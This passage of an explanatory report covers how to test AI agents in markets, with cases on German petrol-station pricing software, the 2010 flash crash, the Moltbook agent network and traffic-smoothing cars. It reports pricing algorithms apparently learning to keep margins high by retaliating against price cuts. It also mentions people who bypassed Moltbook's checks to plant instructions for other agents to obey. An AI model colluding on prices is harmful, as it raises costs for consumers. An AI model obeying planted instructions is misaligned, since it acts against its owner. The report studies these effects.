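Markets with agents on both sides may have more interference than Airbnb did. In the month before the trial, only 21.3% of hosts looked at the page of another home in their area, so Holtz and colleagues think most interference came from guests comparing homes and little from hosts copying each other. An agent can check every rival's price every minute and respond at once, as the pricing agents did in simulation. The distortion on Airbnb is therefore evidence that the problem matters in real markets, but we can infer little from it about how large the distortion would be among agents.

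### Switching one market back and forth

If a pilot has only one market, such as a single office or city, its organisers can give everyone the strong model in some periods and the weak model in others, in random order. Statisticians call this a switchback experiment. Everyone has the same model at any given time, so no one gains from having a better agent than the person they are dealing with.

The number of periods limits what the organisers can learn, however many deals the agents make. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) notes that these experiments can produce many observations but relatively few independent assignments. If the organisers randomly choose three of six weeks for the strong model, there are 20 possible choices, so even the most extreme result would have a two-sided p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. With four of eight weeks, there are 70 choices, and the smallest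 possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

Effects can also carry over from one period to the next. Someone who buys a bicycle in a week with the strong model won't need another the next week, and an agent with a memory may recall which sellers gave in easily. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) studies systems in which the influence of the past fades at a steady rate. With a standard switchback design, the error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the experiment, so halving the error takes an experiment eight times as long. Without carryover, the error could shrink in proportion to T^(−1/2), and halving it would take an experiment four times as long.

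Hu and Wager found that organisers can recover most of this loss by ignoring results from the start of each period, when the previous condition still affects them. Each period must then be long enough to leave useful data, which means fewer switches in the same number of weeks.

*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) warns that switchback designs may be unsuitable where carryover is large, switching is costly or the system changes quickly. A week of trading second-hand goods has large carryover because each item sells only once. Agents that order lunch or book taxis are better candidates because most people start each day with a fresh need.

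### Choosing which side to randomise

In some markets, organisers can reduce interference by randomising the right group of people. Suppose a town has 1,000 hotel rooms and only ten guests, who will each book a room whatever happens. The organisers give a better sales agent to half the rooms, and eight guests choose one of those. The treated rooms get eight bookings and the others get two, so the new agent appears to quadruple bookings. But its total effect is zero, because the guests would have made ten bookings anyway.

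The organisers could randomise the guests instead, so that five meet only the better sales agents and five meet only the ordinary ones. All ten guests would book a room, and the organisers would correctly find no difference.

Johari, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms*, reached the same conclusion with a mathematical model. Randomising either customers or listings gives an unbiased estimate when the side being randomised is very scarce. Johari and Murthy (2026), in *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments*, argue that the larger side's size is misleading as a guide to how much can be learned from it. Most of its participants add very little information, because the number of bookings can never exceed the number of people or rooms on the smaller side.

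Johari and Murthy measure the total effect as the change in the expected number of bookings, divided by the number of participants. In their model, guests arrive one at a time and choose among the rooms still available, without haggling. Their advice therefore applies to whether agents complete a booking, but may not apply to the price they negotiate. It also depends on a large imbalance between the two sides of the market, and neither side is scarce in a second-hand market where everyone both buys and sells.

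Organisers can also randomise buyers and sellers separately and apply the treatment only when a treated buyer meets a treated seller. According to Holtz and colleagues, this two-sided design reduces bias without much loss of precision, but it cannot test a treatment that applies to only one side, such as a tool that sets a seller's prices. Organisers could use the design to compare models, because software could choose the model for each conversation between agents. Each agent would then have to carry its memories from one model to another, which might change how both models behave.

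Two-sided randomisation doesn't remove all interference. A buyer with a strong agent may refuse an offer from a seller with a strong agent because other sellers have weaker ones. Once everyone has a strong agent, that alternative disappears. Deals between two strong agents in a mixed market may therefore differ from deals in a market where all agents are strong.

### Varying the share of people treated

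People will probably adopt agents gradually, so organisers may also want to know what happens when a quarter or half of the people in a market have them. In a randomised saturation design, they first assign each market a share of people who will get agents, then randomly choose those people. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) describes this as a middle course between randomising individuals and randomising whole groups.

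The table applies the simple model to the price estimates from Project Deal. It shows how a person who sells one item and buys another would fare, compared with the same person in a market where everyone has Haiku.

| Share of people with Opus | Person with Opus | Person with Haiku | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | $0 | $0 |
| 25% | +$3.85 | −$1.28 | $0 |
| 50% | +$2.57 | −$2.57 | $0 |
| 75% | +$1.28 | −$3.85 | $0 |
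| 100% | $0 | – | $0 |

In every mixed market, the person with Opus does $5.13 better than the person with Haiku. An individual trial would show the same advantage in all three, but not the growing losses of people who keep the weaker model. Everyone has a reason to upgrade, but nobody gains on price once everyone has done so. If Opus costs each person $1 more to run, they all end up $1 worse off. This is a social dilemma like the one facing the two firms in the pricing game. Real effects may not change as steadily as assumed here.

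The design needs many markets because the organisers divide them among several shares. With 24 markets and five shares, each share gets only about five markets. The markets must also be isolated from one another. *Independent-Set Design of Experiments for Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects under Network Interference* (2023) notes that estimates become inaccurate without this isolation. Human shoppers may stay in their own town out of habit, but an agent can search a hundred towns in a minute, so the software may have to enforce the boundaries.

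### What replays add

Replaying a recorded pilot with different models makes some of these comparisons much cheaper. The organisers of Project Deal could use their interviews and item lists to simulate the missing market in which everyone has Haiku, then repeat the simulation with each share of Opus listed in the table. The same people would appear in every condition, so differences between participants could not explain differences between conditions.

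As in the book market, more replays average out luck in the trading but add no new people. Suppose a market's average result varies with a standard deviation of 3 because of who takes part and 4 because of luck in the trading. A single run then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or 5. Averaging 100 replays of the same pilot reduces it to √(3² + 4²/100), or about 3.03, and more replays can't bring it below 3.

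A replay also leaves out the participants, so researchers have to assume that they would have given the same instructions in every condition and not changed them. In a real pilot lasting several months, someone whose agent kept overpaying might cut its budget, take over the bargaining or leave. Each response would change the market for the other participants.

Interference makes it harder to generalise to people who never joined. The absence of some kinds of patient from a drug trial doesn't alter the results of those who took part, but the absence of professional resellers from a market might have kept prices low for all the volunteers. Even a replay that captured every volunteer perfectly could then give the wrong prices for an open market.

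### Expanding in stages

Organisers can limit harm from problems they haven't foreseen by giving agents more freedom in stages. The agents might at first only recommend actions, then trade with capped stakes, and finally act for a wider public.

The opening stage tests people and agents together. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied a negotiation game in which people could ask an AI system for advice, get feedback on their own proposals or let the system act for them. Of the people who asked for a proposal, 70.6% submitted it unchanged and 29.4% edited it first. Such editing may catch an agent's mistakes, so good results at this stage don't show how the agents would do without human editing. Participants also chose whether to use the AI system, which made its effect hard to separate from differences between users and non-users. The paper recommends further experiments with randomly assigned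 rounds in which everyone must delegate.

At the second stage, organisers need to cap the stakes for the whole group as well as for each user. If 10,000 agents can each spend $50, a mistake they all make could cost $500,000.

Results may also look better at a small stage than at a large one. In the model based on Project Deal, early users gain $4.87 each when 5% of people have the stronger agent, but this advantage falls to zero as the rest of the market catches up. Organisers can watch for this by measuring the results of people without agents and keeping some markets at the earlier stage for comparison.

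Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend judging an agent's conduct along the way, such as how often it violates a constraint, as well as its final results. A plan for a second-hand market might combine both kinds of measure with figures for the whole group. The limits here are invented:

| Stage | Measures for each user | Measures for the group | Stop expanding if |
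|---|---|---|---|
| Agents recommend, and people approve each offer | Share of offers that people edit or reject | Whether different agents recommend the same price | People reject more than 30% of offers |
| Agents trade alone, up to $50 per person and $10,000 a day in total | Savings, unwanted purchases and broken spending limits | Prices paid by people without agents | People without agents pay 3% more than in comparison markets |
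| Agents trade for anyone in the city | The same, for a random sample of users | Total welfare, and the largest seller's share of sales | One seller's share doubles within a month |

Organisers should set these rules before they see any results, because a team that has worked on a product for a year can usually justify continuing. They also need to decide how to handle repeated checks. If they test each week's new data for harm at the 5% level, a harmless agent has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of triggering at least one false alarm in ten weeks. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but could delay the response to real harm.

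The organisers must also be able to stop the pilot in practice. Qi and colleagues include channels for human approval and takeover, and a way to undo actions, among the basic parts of an agent system. When many agents are trading, the organisers must decide what happens to open offers and to goods that a buyer has already promised to someone else.

### Rules for trials in real conditions

The European Union's AI Act provides for trials inside and outside regulatory sandboxes. The law firm CMS describes a sandbox as a supervised environment where providers can develop and test AI systems, including under real conditions where appropriate. Articles 57 to 59 cover sandboxes, and Articles 60 and 61 cover testing high-risk systems outside them. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring and in assessing people's credit.

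As adopted in 2024, Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires an approved test plan and oversight by qualified people. It limits a test to six months, with a possible six-month extension, and requires that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 61 requires participants' informed consent.

The EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Each member state originally had to set up a sandbox by 2 August 2026, but CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* gives the new deadline as 2 August 2027. The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office create a sandbox for the whole Union. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the provisions that extend real-world testing and access to sandboxes have applied since 2 August 2026.

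A market for used bicycles would probably fall outside the high-risk category, while agents that screen job applicants could fall within it. Even in high-risk trials, consent and reversal mainly protect people the organisers can identify. If an agent in a trial gets its user a job, the applicant who would otherwise have been hired may never have heard of the trial. Reversing the decision weeks later might not help if that person has since taken a worse job.

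The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms and relies on existing rules for AI rather than new ones. It also runs a voluntary programme, AI Live Testing. The programme is for firms with a mature prototype that they expect to launch soon, according to the FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026). Bloomberg's *Barclays, Lloyds, UBS Among Banks Picked by UK FCA for AI Tests* (2026) reports that the tests involve real customers in a controlled live market.

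The second group of eight firms began testing in April 2026 and is due to finish by the end of the year. The FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The FCA's list of uses includes payments by agents, investment support and checks for money laundering, but no trial in which agents bargain with one another.

The payments company GoCardless took part, and its *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes a trial in which a donor to the food-bank charity Trussell discusses a regular donation with an agent and then confirms the payment. The process went live in September 2026. It tests whether people can authorise a payment safely in a chat, but it has no second agent whose behaviour could affect the result.

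Most British financial firms that use agents also appear to be at the recommending stage. In a Bank of England and FCA survey described in The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses.

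The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA expects firms to prepare for customers who send their own agents. Firms should work out how to recognise such an agent, what its owner has allowed it to do and whether to accept its payments. A bank could test those checks with one customer's agent at a time, but it would have to test many agents together to find out what happens when thousands of them move their owners' savings to the same account on the same morning.

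## What agents in open use have shown

A pilot lasts weeks or months, and its participants have agreed to take part. Once agents are in general use, researchers can follow them for years across a whole country, while the owners pursue their own profit. But researchers don't decide who gets an agent, so people who choose to use one may differ from people who don't. There is also often no public record of who used which agent. These problems affected studies of German petrol stations, the 2010 flash crash and a social network for AI agents in different ways.

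### Pricing software at German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report every price change within a minute. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these reports to follow 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. The stations' margins, after subtracting tax and the regional wholesale price, averaged 8.3 cents per litre.

The reports don't reveal how a station sets its prices. According to trade publications, self-learning pricing software became widely available in Germany in mid-2017, but its suppliers keep their customer lists secret. Assad and colleagues therefore looked for the week in which each station's behaviour changed most, using three measures. Among stations with a clear break, these changed on average as follows:

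- The number of price changes per day rose from 6 to 9.
- The time taken to respond to a rival's price change fell from 64 minutes to 54.
- The size of a price change rose from 2.7 cents to 2.9.

A station counted as an adopter of the software if at least two of its measures showed breaks within four weeks of each other, and 3,323 stations met this rule. The method could have found breaks at any time in the three years, but over half fell in the spring or summer of 2017, which supports the idea that it was detecting the new software.

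Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, so simply comparing them with other stations could mislead. Well-managed stations might also be more likely both to buy software and to earn more. To get closer to random assignment, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. If a head office subsidises the software, a station may adopt it for reasons unrelated to local conditions. This approach fails if head offices made other changes at the same time, such as introducing a new pricing strategy.

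### When one rival adopts, and when both do

Adoption raised a station's average margin by about 9%. The results from postcodes with exactly two stations are more revealing. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Adoption in a two-station postcode | Change in average margin, cents per litre | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One station | −0.8 | −2.4 to +0.8 |
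| Both stations | +3.2 | +0.8 to +5.6 |
| Both, first six months | +0.6 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| Both, months 7 to 12 | +1.2 | 0.0 to +2.4 |
| Both, after a year | +3.9 | +0.4 to +7.4 |

The increase of 3.2 cents is about 38% of the usual margin. This estimate is imprecise because both stations adopted in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes. It has also changed between versions of the study. The 28% that Hammond and colleagues quote comes from the first version, published in 2020. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe a later version that used four measures, including responses to changes in oil prices and the weather. In that version, the average effect of adoption was about 15%, and the effect was almost 40% in markets where all two or three stations adopted. The published article (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024)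 keeps the central finding that margins in these small markets rise only if every station adopts.

Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that the algorithms gradually learned not to compete, but the evidence for a delay is weaker than that for the eventual increase. The estimates were already positive in the first year, and the intervals overlap so much that margins could have been rising steadily from the start.

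When both stations had adopted the software, a station was also 18 percentage points more likely to answer its rival's price cut with its own within five minutes. Their responses to price increases showed no similar change. In markets without the software, the station that usually charged more undercut its rival on about 10% of days. Assad and colleagues estimate that this practically stopped once both stations had adopted it, although the estimate is only weakly significant.

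### Could something other than collusion explain it?

Better forecasts of demand or costs could raise margins without any collusion, but they should also help a station that has no rival nearby. Assad and colleagues found no significant change in the average margins of such stations. This does not rule out better forecasts as the cause, because the interval for that estimate is roughly −0.7 to +1.3 cents, which includes the 0.9 cents gained by stations with rivals. The two-station markets provide a better test. If better forecasts were the cause, margins should have risen when only one station adopted, but they did not.

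Margins rose over time, which is evidence against another explanation, that the algorithms charged high prices because they were bad at competing. If that were the reason, margins should have started high and fallen as the software improved. Margins did not change in markets where only one of two firms had the faster software, so a theory by the economists Brown and MacKay doesn't seem to explain the increase either. It predicts that prices can increase without collusion when one firm can change its prices faster than another, and the effect should be greatest in those markets.

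The researchers could not rule out that rival stations bought the same software. A shared supplier could coordinate prices by pooling its customers' data, which would be a different problem from two independent programs learning to cooperate. For this reason, Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of pricing software. Sources also disagree about whether the Danish supplier a2i Systems operated in Germany. A trade magazine reported in December 2017 that a2i's software had been available to German stations since that summer, and Harrington (2024) describes it as widely adopted there. But the company told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in the German market.

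*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the research, rated the 2020 version of the study as "weak positive" evidence. The later versions used better measures of adoption, but nobody has yet checked the inferred adopters against a list of actual customers.

### How well the pricing simulations predicted this

The simulated sellers of Calvano and colleagues also needed time to learn and kept prices high by responding to price cuts. The real market resembles the simulated one in another way, because the German reporting rule lets every station see its rivals' prices almost immediately.

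The timescales don't match, however. A station that changes its price nine times a day makes about 3,300 changes in a year, whereas the Q-learning algorithms took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. If the stations' software learned to collude, it must have learned differently. Suppliers say they first train their algorithms on historical data, which could shorten the process. The most detailed public description of such software, from a2i, doesn't mention the random price experiments that Q-learning relies on. The simulations therefore predicted the direction of the change and the pattern of retaliation, but perhaps not the mechanism behind them.

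The simulations could not have predicted the effect on the whole market, because they began with algorithms already in place at every firm. In Germany, both stations had adopted pricing algorithms in only about 8% of two-station postcodes by the end of 2018. A 38% increase in margins in 8% of markets raises the average margin across all of them by about 3%. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) studied the decision to adopt in a laboratory experiment. Participants chose the algorithm between 45% and 86% of the time, depending on the conditions, and there was only limited evidence that it encouraged collusion.

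Since 1 April 2026, German fuel stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, but can still cut them at any time, according to Mondaq's *Fuel Prices And Competition Law*. A station that undercuts its rival cannot raise its price again until noon, and neither can a rival that retaliates. This could make high prices easier or harder to sustain, and a simulation could test the effect at little expense. In *Andreas Mundt zur Kontrolle der Kraftstoffpreise*, a statement from April 2026, the head of Germany's competition authority said the rule had ended a pattern of up to 50 price changes a day. It had not lowered prices in the short term, though crude oil had become more expensive when the rule began.

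### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two responsible regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, could trace orders to individual traders, so they had the kind of record that is missing for petrol stations. Their joint report of September 2010 describes how the crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index:

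1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual-fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much, bought some of these contracts. At 2:41 they began selling to reduce their holdings, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes.
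3. With few other buyers left, the fast traders mostly passed contracts to one another. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.
4. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to recover.

The selling program sold more contracts when trading volume rose, as if higher volume meant the market could absorb them. If genuine demand produces 10,000 trades in one minute, the program sells 900 contracts in the next. If fast traders resell contracts to one another until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though no new long-term buyer has appeared. Its sales give the fast traders more contracts to resell, which raises volume again.

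In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) compared how fast traders behaved during the crash and on the three previous days. The traders didn't change their pattern of trading when prices fell. This suggests that their programs were not malfunctioning, and testing each program in ordinary conditions would probably have found nothing wrong.

The cause is still disputed. The exchange's operator, CME Group, objected that the fund's sales were a legitimate hedge and made up only a small part of the day's trading. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with spoofing (placing orders one intends to cancel in order to move the price) and said he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, concluded that his orders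 were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and blamed the state of the market that day combined with the fund's large sale. Even a complete record of orders cannot settle this, because nobody can observe the same afternoon without Sarao or without the fund.

A simulation can remove either of them. Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2012) built a simulated E-mini market that produced a similar crash, but only two years after the event. Their result shows that such a mechanism could have caused the crash but does not establish that it did.

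An order-book simulation could in principle have warned of the danger earlier if it had included a large seller that followed volume and ignored price. That was not an obvious choice, because the same fund company had made a sale of similar size some months before using methods that took account of price and time, and that sale took more than five hours. A modeller who copied the earlier sale would have left out a seller that ignored price.

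### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook is a discussion site similar to Reddit, launched in late January 2026, on which AI agents post, comment and vote. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows the site's home page, which claims more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. Since there are fewer posts than accounts, at least a million accounts must never have posted, so the number of registered accounts is a poor measure of how many agents take part. In *MoltNet* (2026), Feng, Huang and colleagues followed 148,000 agents over the site's first month.

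A few posts and accounts dominated the site. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis by Wang and colleagues in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in human social and economic systems. The busiest account studied in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes.

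Feng and colleagues found that agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others. They compare this to human conformity. The finding is compatible with so few posts receiving upvotes, since agents can still respond to the few they get. But nobody assigned the upvotes at random, so an agent might post more on a popular subject because upvotes influenced it, because the subject was in the news, or because its owner saw the upvotes and rewrote its instructions. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) separated such explanations on a human news site by giving randomly chosen comments an early vote. A similar experiment on Moltbook could show whether votes themselves change what agents do.

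### How much of Moltbook was human-directed?

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that there are no human users in the interaction loop, but other studies suggest that people still influence what agents post. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write files that specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some leave the agent more freedom than others. People also bypassed the site's checks to run spam campaigns and plant instructions for other agents to obey. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) notes that one person may control several agents and that some content may come from people imitating agents.

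*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate human influence from autonomous activity partly by timing. Many agents check Moltbook on a fixed schedule, called a heartbeat, while a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Regularity is measured by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. A value below 0.5 counts as regular, automated posting.

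*Autoreflection* (2026) points out that irregular posting does not prove that a human was involved. An agent may reply to a mention between heartbeats, stop when its owner closes a laptop, or check the site and decide not to post. The last possibility alone can make the test give the wrong result. If an agent checks exactly every 30 minutes and posts with probability p each time, independently of earlier checks, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). An agent that posts after half its checks therefore scores about 0.71 without human intervention. To score below 0.5, it would have to post after more than three-quarters of them.

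Regular posting shows only that software triggered the posts. An owner could write a file telling an agent to promote a cryptocurrency every half hour, and the agent would look fully autonomous by this measure. Researchers therefore can't tell from a count of regular accounts how many agents chose their own subjects. They would need the owners' files and instructions, which the public posts don't contain.

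### Compared with simulated societies

As in the simulated societies described earlier, agents on Moltbook pass on information and react to one another. The extreme concentration of attention on the site is unsurprising. In 1999, the physicists Barabási and Albert showed that networks develop a few very popular members if newcomers tend to connect to those that are already popular. A feed that ranks posts by popularity can have the same effect without humanlike social behaviour, so a simulation with a ranked feed could have predicted the general pattern. It is also hard to tell how much of the pattern is specific to agents, because *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* has no comparison with a human site. The paper calls this its most important gap.

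On Moltbook, some accounts flooded the forums and votes piled up on a few posts. Roytburg and Ippolito's simulated network, which borrowed its personas from Moltbook, deliberately suppressed both patterns. If agents running on one model wrote too large a share of the posts, the software temporarily barred them from posting. It also shuffled each agent's feed slightly so that the agents would not all comment on the same posts. These controls were sensible for comparing models fairly, but a forecast of Moltbook would have needed to leave them out.

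Unlike most earlier simulations, this one used a mixture of models. Checking whether the model also influences popularity on Moltbook would require knowing which model runs each account, and an owner could change the model without changing the account's name.

Simulations such as Smallville left out the agents' owners. The researchers wrote the starting instructions for every agent, and nobody outside the town had anything to gain from what the agents did. On Moltbook, owners could profit from attention, and some evaded the site's rules to get it. A simulation could represent this by giving each agent an owner with a goal, a budget and the ability to rewrite the agent's instructions. Before Moltbook opened, however, the simulation's designers would have had to guess how many owners would be spammers, because they had no data for an estimate.

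## Studies that compare a simulation with the real thing

Moltbook and the simulated societies differed in too many ways for their similarities to show how well simulations predict real behaviour. A more direct test is to measure the same behaviour in a simulation and in reality. Roboticists call the difference between the two results the sim-to-real gap. Researchers have studied this gap for cars in heavy traffic, a small shop and customer-service conversations.

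### Traffic jams on a ring

Models of individual drivers reproduce traffic jams that have no visible cause. One driver brakes slightly, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and the disturbance grows into a wave of stopping and starting that moves backwards along the road. In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues showed that this also happens when about 20 real people drive round a ring, each following the car in front. Waves formed even though there were no junctions, lane changes or obstacles.

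Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre track. One car could control its own speed, although a person steered it. The researchers waited for a stop-and-go wave to form, then set that car's target speed close to the average speed of the traffic. A car that holds the average speed goes as far in the same time as one that keeps stopping and starting, but it brakes less and is steadier for the drivers behind it to follow.

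The simplest program, FollowerStopper, adjusts this target to the gap ahead. If the two cars are moving equally fast, it drives at the target speed when the gap is more than 6 metres, slows to the speed of the car in front as the gap shrinks to 5.25 metres, and stops at 4.5 metres. These distances grow when the controlled car is catching up:

distance = distance at equal speeds + (closing speed)² / (2 × d)

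Here d is a braking rate, set to 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second squared for the three distances in the order given. At a closing speed of 3 metres per second, the car starts slowing at 15 metres and stops at 7.5.

Stern and colleagues chose the settings for their programs partly in a simulation with a model of human drivers fitted to data, and partly in road tests. They then ran three experiments on the ring:

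| How the controlled car chose its speed | Fuel used with waves, litres per 100 km | Fuel used in the best controlled period | Change in fuel | Change in cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper, with a target set by an observer | 24.6 | 14.1 | −42.5% | +14.1% |
| A trained human driver, with a target set by an observer | 21.8 | 17.0 | −22.1% | +9.8% |
| A program that estimated the average speed itself | 29.0 | 20.9 | −28.1% | −2.5% |

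The wave returned when the researchers switched FollowerStopper off, which is good evidence that the controlled car caused the improvement. The size of the improvement is less certain. Each row comes from a single run of 7 to 10 minutes and uses the best period of control. In the first experiment, the researchers used a target of 7.5 metres per second twice. Fuel use was 14.1 litres the first time, a reduction of 42.5%, and 16.7 litres the second time, a reduction of 32%. Averaged over the whole time FollowerStopper was on, the reduction was about a third.

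The target speed also had to be accurate. When it was set to 8 metres per second, only slightly faster than the traffic could flow, the controlled car kept catching up with the car in front and a wave formed again. An observer could see every car on the ring and work out the right speed, but on a public road the software would have to estimate it.

### From a simulator to Interstate 24

The CIRCLES project tried traffic smoothing on Interstate 24, a busy highway near Nashville, Tennessee. According to the project page, CPS-VO's *Congestion Impacts Reduction via CAV-in-the-loop Lagrangian Energy Smoothing (CIRCLES)*, smoothing could cut the energy used by real traffic by at least 10%. A project plan published by the US Department of Energy required the method to save energy in simulation before the team could test it with a medium-sized group of cars.

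*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team trained controllers for automated cars on the road. The team had previously used large traffic simulations, but these were slow and needed careful calibration, which means adjusting their settings until the output fits known data. For Interstate 24, the team built a simpler, one-lane simulator. The first car replays a human drive recorded on the highway, and automated cars and simulated human drivers follow it. In the version used for evaluation, each automated car has 24 simulated drivers behind it, so 4% of the cars behind the first are automated.

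A standard formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, controls the simulated humans:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

Here a is the driver's maximum acceleration, v is the current speed and v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road. The exponent δ controls how acceleration falls as the driver nears that speed. The current gap is s, and s* is the gap the driver wants, which is larger at higher speeds and when the car is closing in on the one ahead. Suppose v is half of v₀, δ is 4 and the driver wants a gap of 20 metres. With a gap of 40 metres, the driver accelerates at 69% of the maximum. With a gap of 20 metres, the acceleration is slightly negative, so the driver begins to slow down.

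The simulator tests whether an automated car can smooth waves like the recorded ones, if the drivers behind it behave as the formula assumes. It does not show whether jams will form on Interstate 24, because Jang and colleagues deliberately chose settings that make small disturbances grow.

Moving from the ring to the road required several changes. A central server estimated suitable speeds from commercial traffic data, which were averaged over all lanes and over stretches of 500 to 800 metres and arrived about three minutes late. In that time, a car travelling at 72 kilometres per hour covers 3.6 kilometres, more than half of the four-mile test section. The controller also had to avoid leaving gaps that other drivers would cut into, so the team added lane changes to the simulator to test how well its controllers handled them. The team developed two kinds of controller. One set the car's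 acceleration directly, and the other worked through adaptive cruise control, the system in ordinary cars that keeps a chosen speed and distance.

From 14 to 18 November 2022, 100 cars drove in the morning rush hour to test findings from the simulations, according to *A Roadmap For Flow Smoothing Via Connected And Automated Vehicles (CAV) In California* by Caltrans, the state's transport department. Caltrans reports that the controllers transferred well to new environments. The controllers that worked had a speed planner that gave enough warning of slow traffic ahead, and they followed its advice without falling too far behind other cars.

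### How much fuel did the cars save?

The simulated savings varied greatly with the scenario:

| Where | Automated cars | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated California freeway, with traffic ahead slowed to 18 km/h | 10% of traffic | 25% less fuel |
| Simulation for an earlier four-car test on Interstate 24 | 4 cars | About 11% less energy |
| Simulated bottleneck, comparing many controllers | A small share of traffic | From 0.6% less to 8.2% more distance per unit of fuel |
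| Interstate 24, November 2022 | 100 cars | 15–20% less energy near the controlled cars |

The first three results come from Jang and colleagues. The last comes from *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a blog post by the Berkeley researchers. It says only that the field tests "suggest" savings of this size and gives no margin of error.

A 15% to 20% cut in energy use means that a car travels 18% to 25% further on the same fuel. The road result therefore looks more than twice as large as the best result from the simulated bottleneck. The effect on traffic as a whole may still be much smaller, because the road result covers only the area around the controlled cars. If one vehicle in five used 17.5% less energy and the others saved nothing, the total would fall by 3.5%.

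The measurement on the highway is also harder to interpret than the one on the ring. On the ring, Stern and colleagues read fuel consumption from a device in every car. Roadside cameras record only how cars move, so on the highway researchers have to estimate energy use from the cars' movements. The researchers also could not hold everything else fixed while they switched the controllers off, because traffic on a public road changes with the weather, accidents and the number of commuters.

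The effect on speeds has more direct support. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, tested a hand-written controller during the same week and found that one car using it in one of the four lanes reduced swings in speed over time and differences in speed between vehicles. Cameras along the highway tracked all the vehicles, so this result does not depend on an energy model.

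In the earlier four-car test, the team checked the simulator by replaying the recorded movements of the automated cars and the cars in front of them. Jang and colleagues report a small gap between simulation and reality. This kind of check shows that an automated car drives on the road much as it did in the simulator. It is weaker evidence about fuel savings for the human drivers behind if the replay still uses a formula to simulate their driving.

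The traffic simulations correctly predicted that a few controlled cars could smooth the flow. They were much less useful for predicting how much energy this would save. The simulated results ranged from a slight loss to a 25% saving, so almost any plausible measurement on the road would have agreed with one of them.

### A simulated vending business and a real shop

The cars on Interstate 24 affected other drivers only by how they moved, but a shopkeeper also has to deal with what customers say. Vending-Bench, a test developed by the AI safety company Andon Labs, has language models run a simulated vending-machine business. Its original version calculates customers' purchases with a formula, so no customer can ask for a discount.

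To find out how the simulated results would carry over to the physical world, Andon Labs and Anthropic set up the office shop mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran the shop, a small refrigerator and some baskets of goods, for about a month in early 2025. It chose products, set prices, ordered stock and talked to customers on Slack. The pilot was still partly a simulation, because Claudius could not send real emails and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making this apparent to the model.

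The shop lost money. Some of Claudius's mistakes were ordinary business errors that a simulation without talking customers could also reveal. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and it raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It kept selling Coke Zero for $3 beside a refrigerator where employees could get it free, even after a customer pointed this out.

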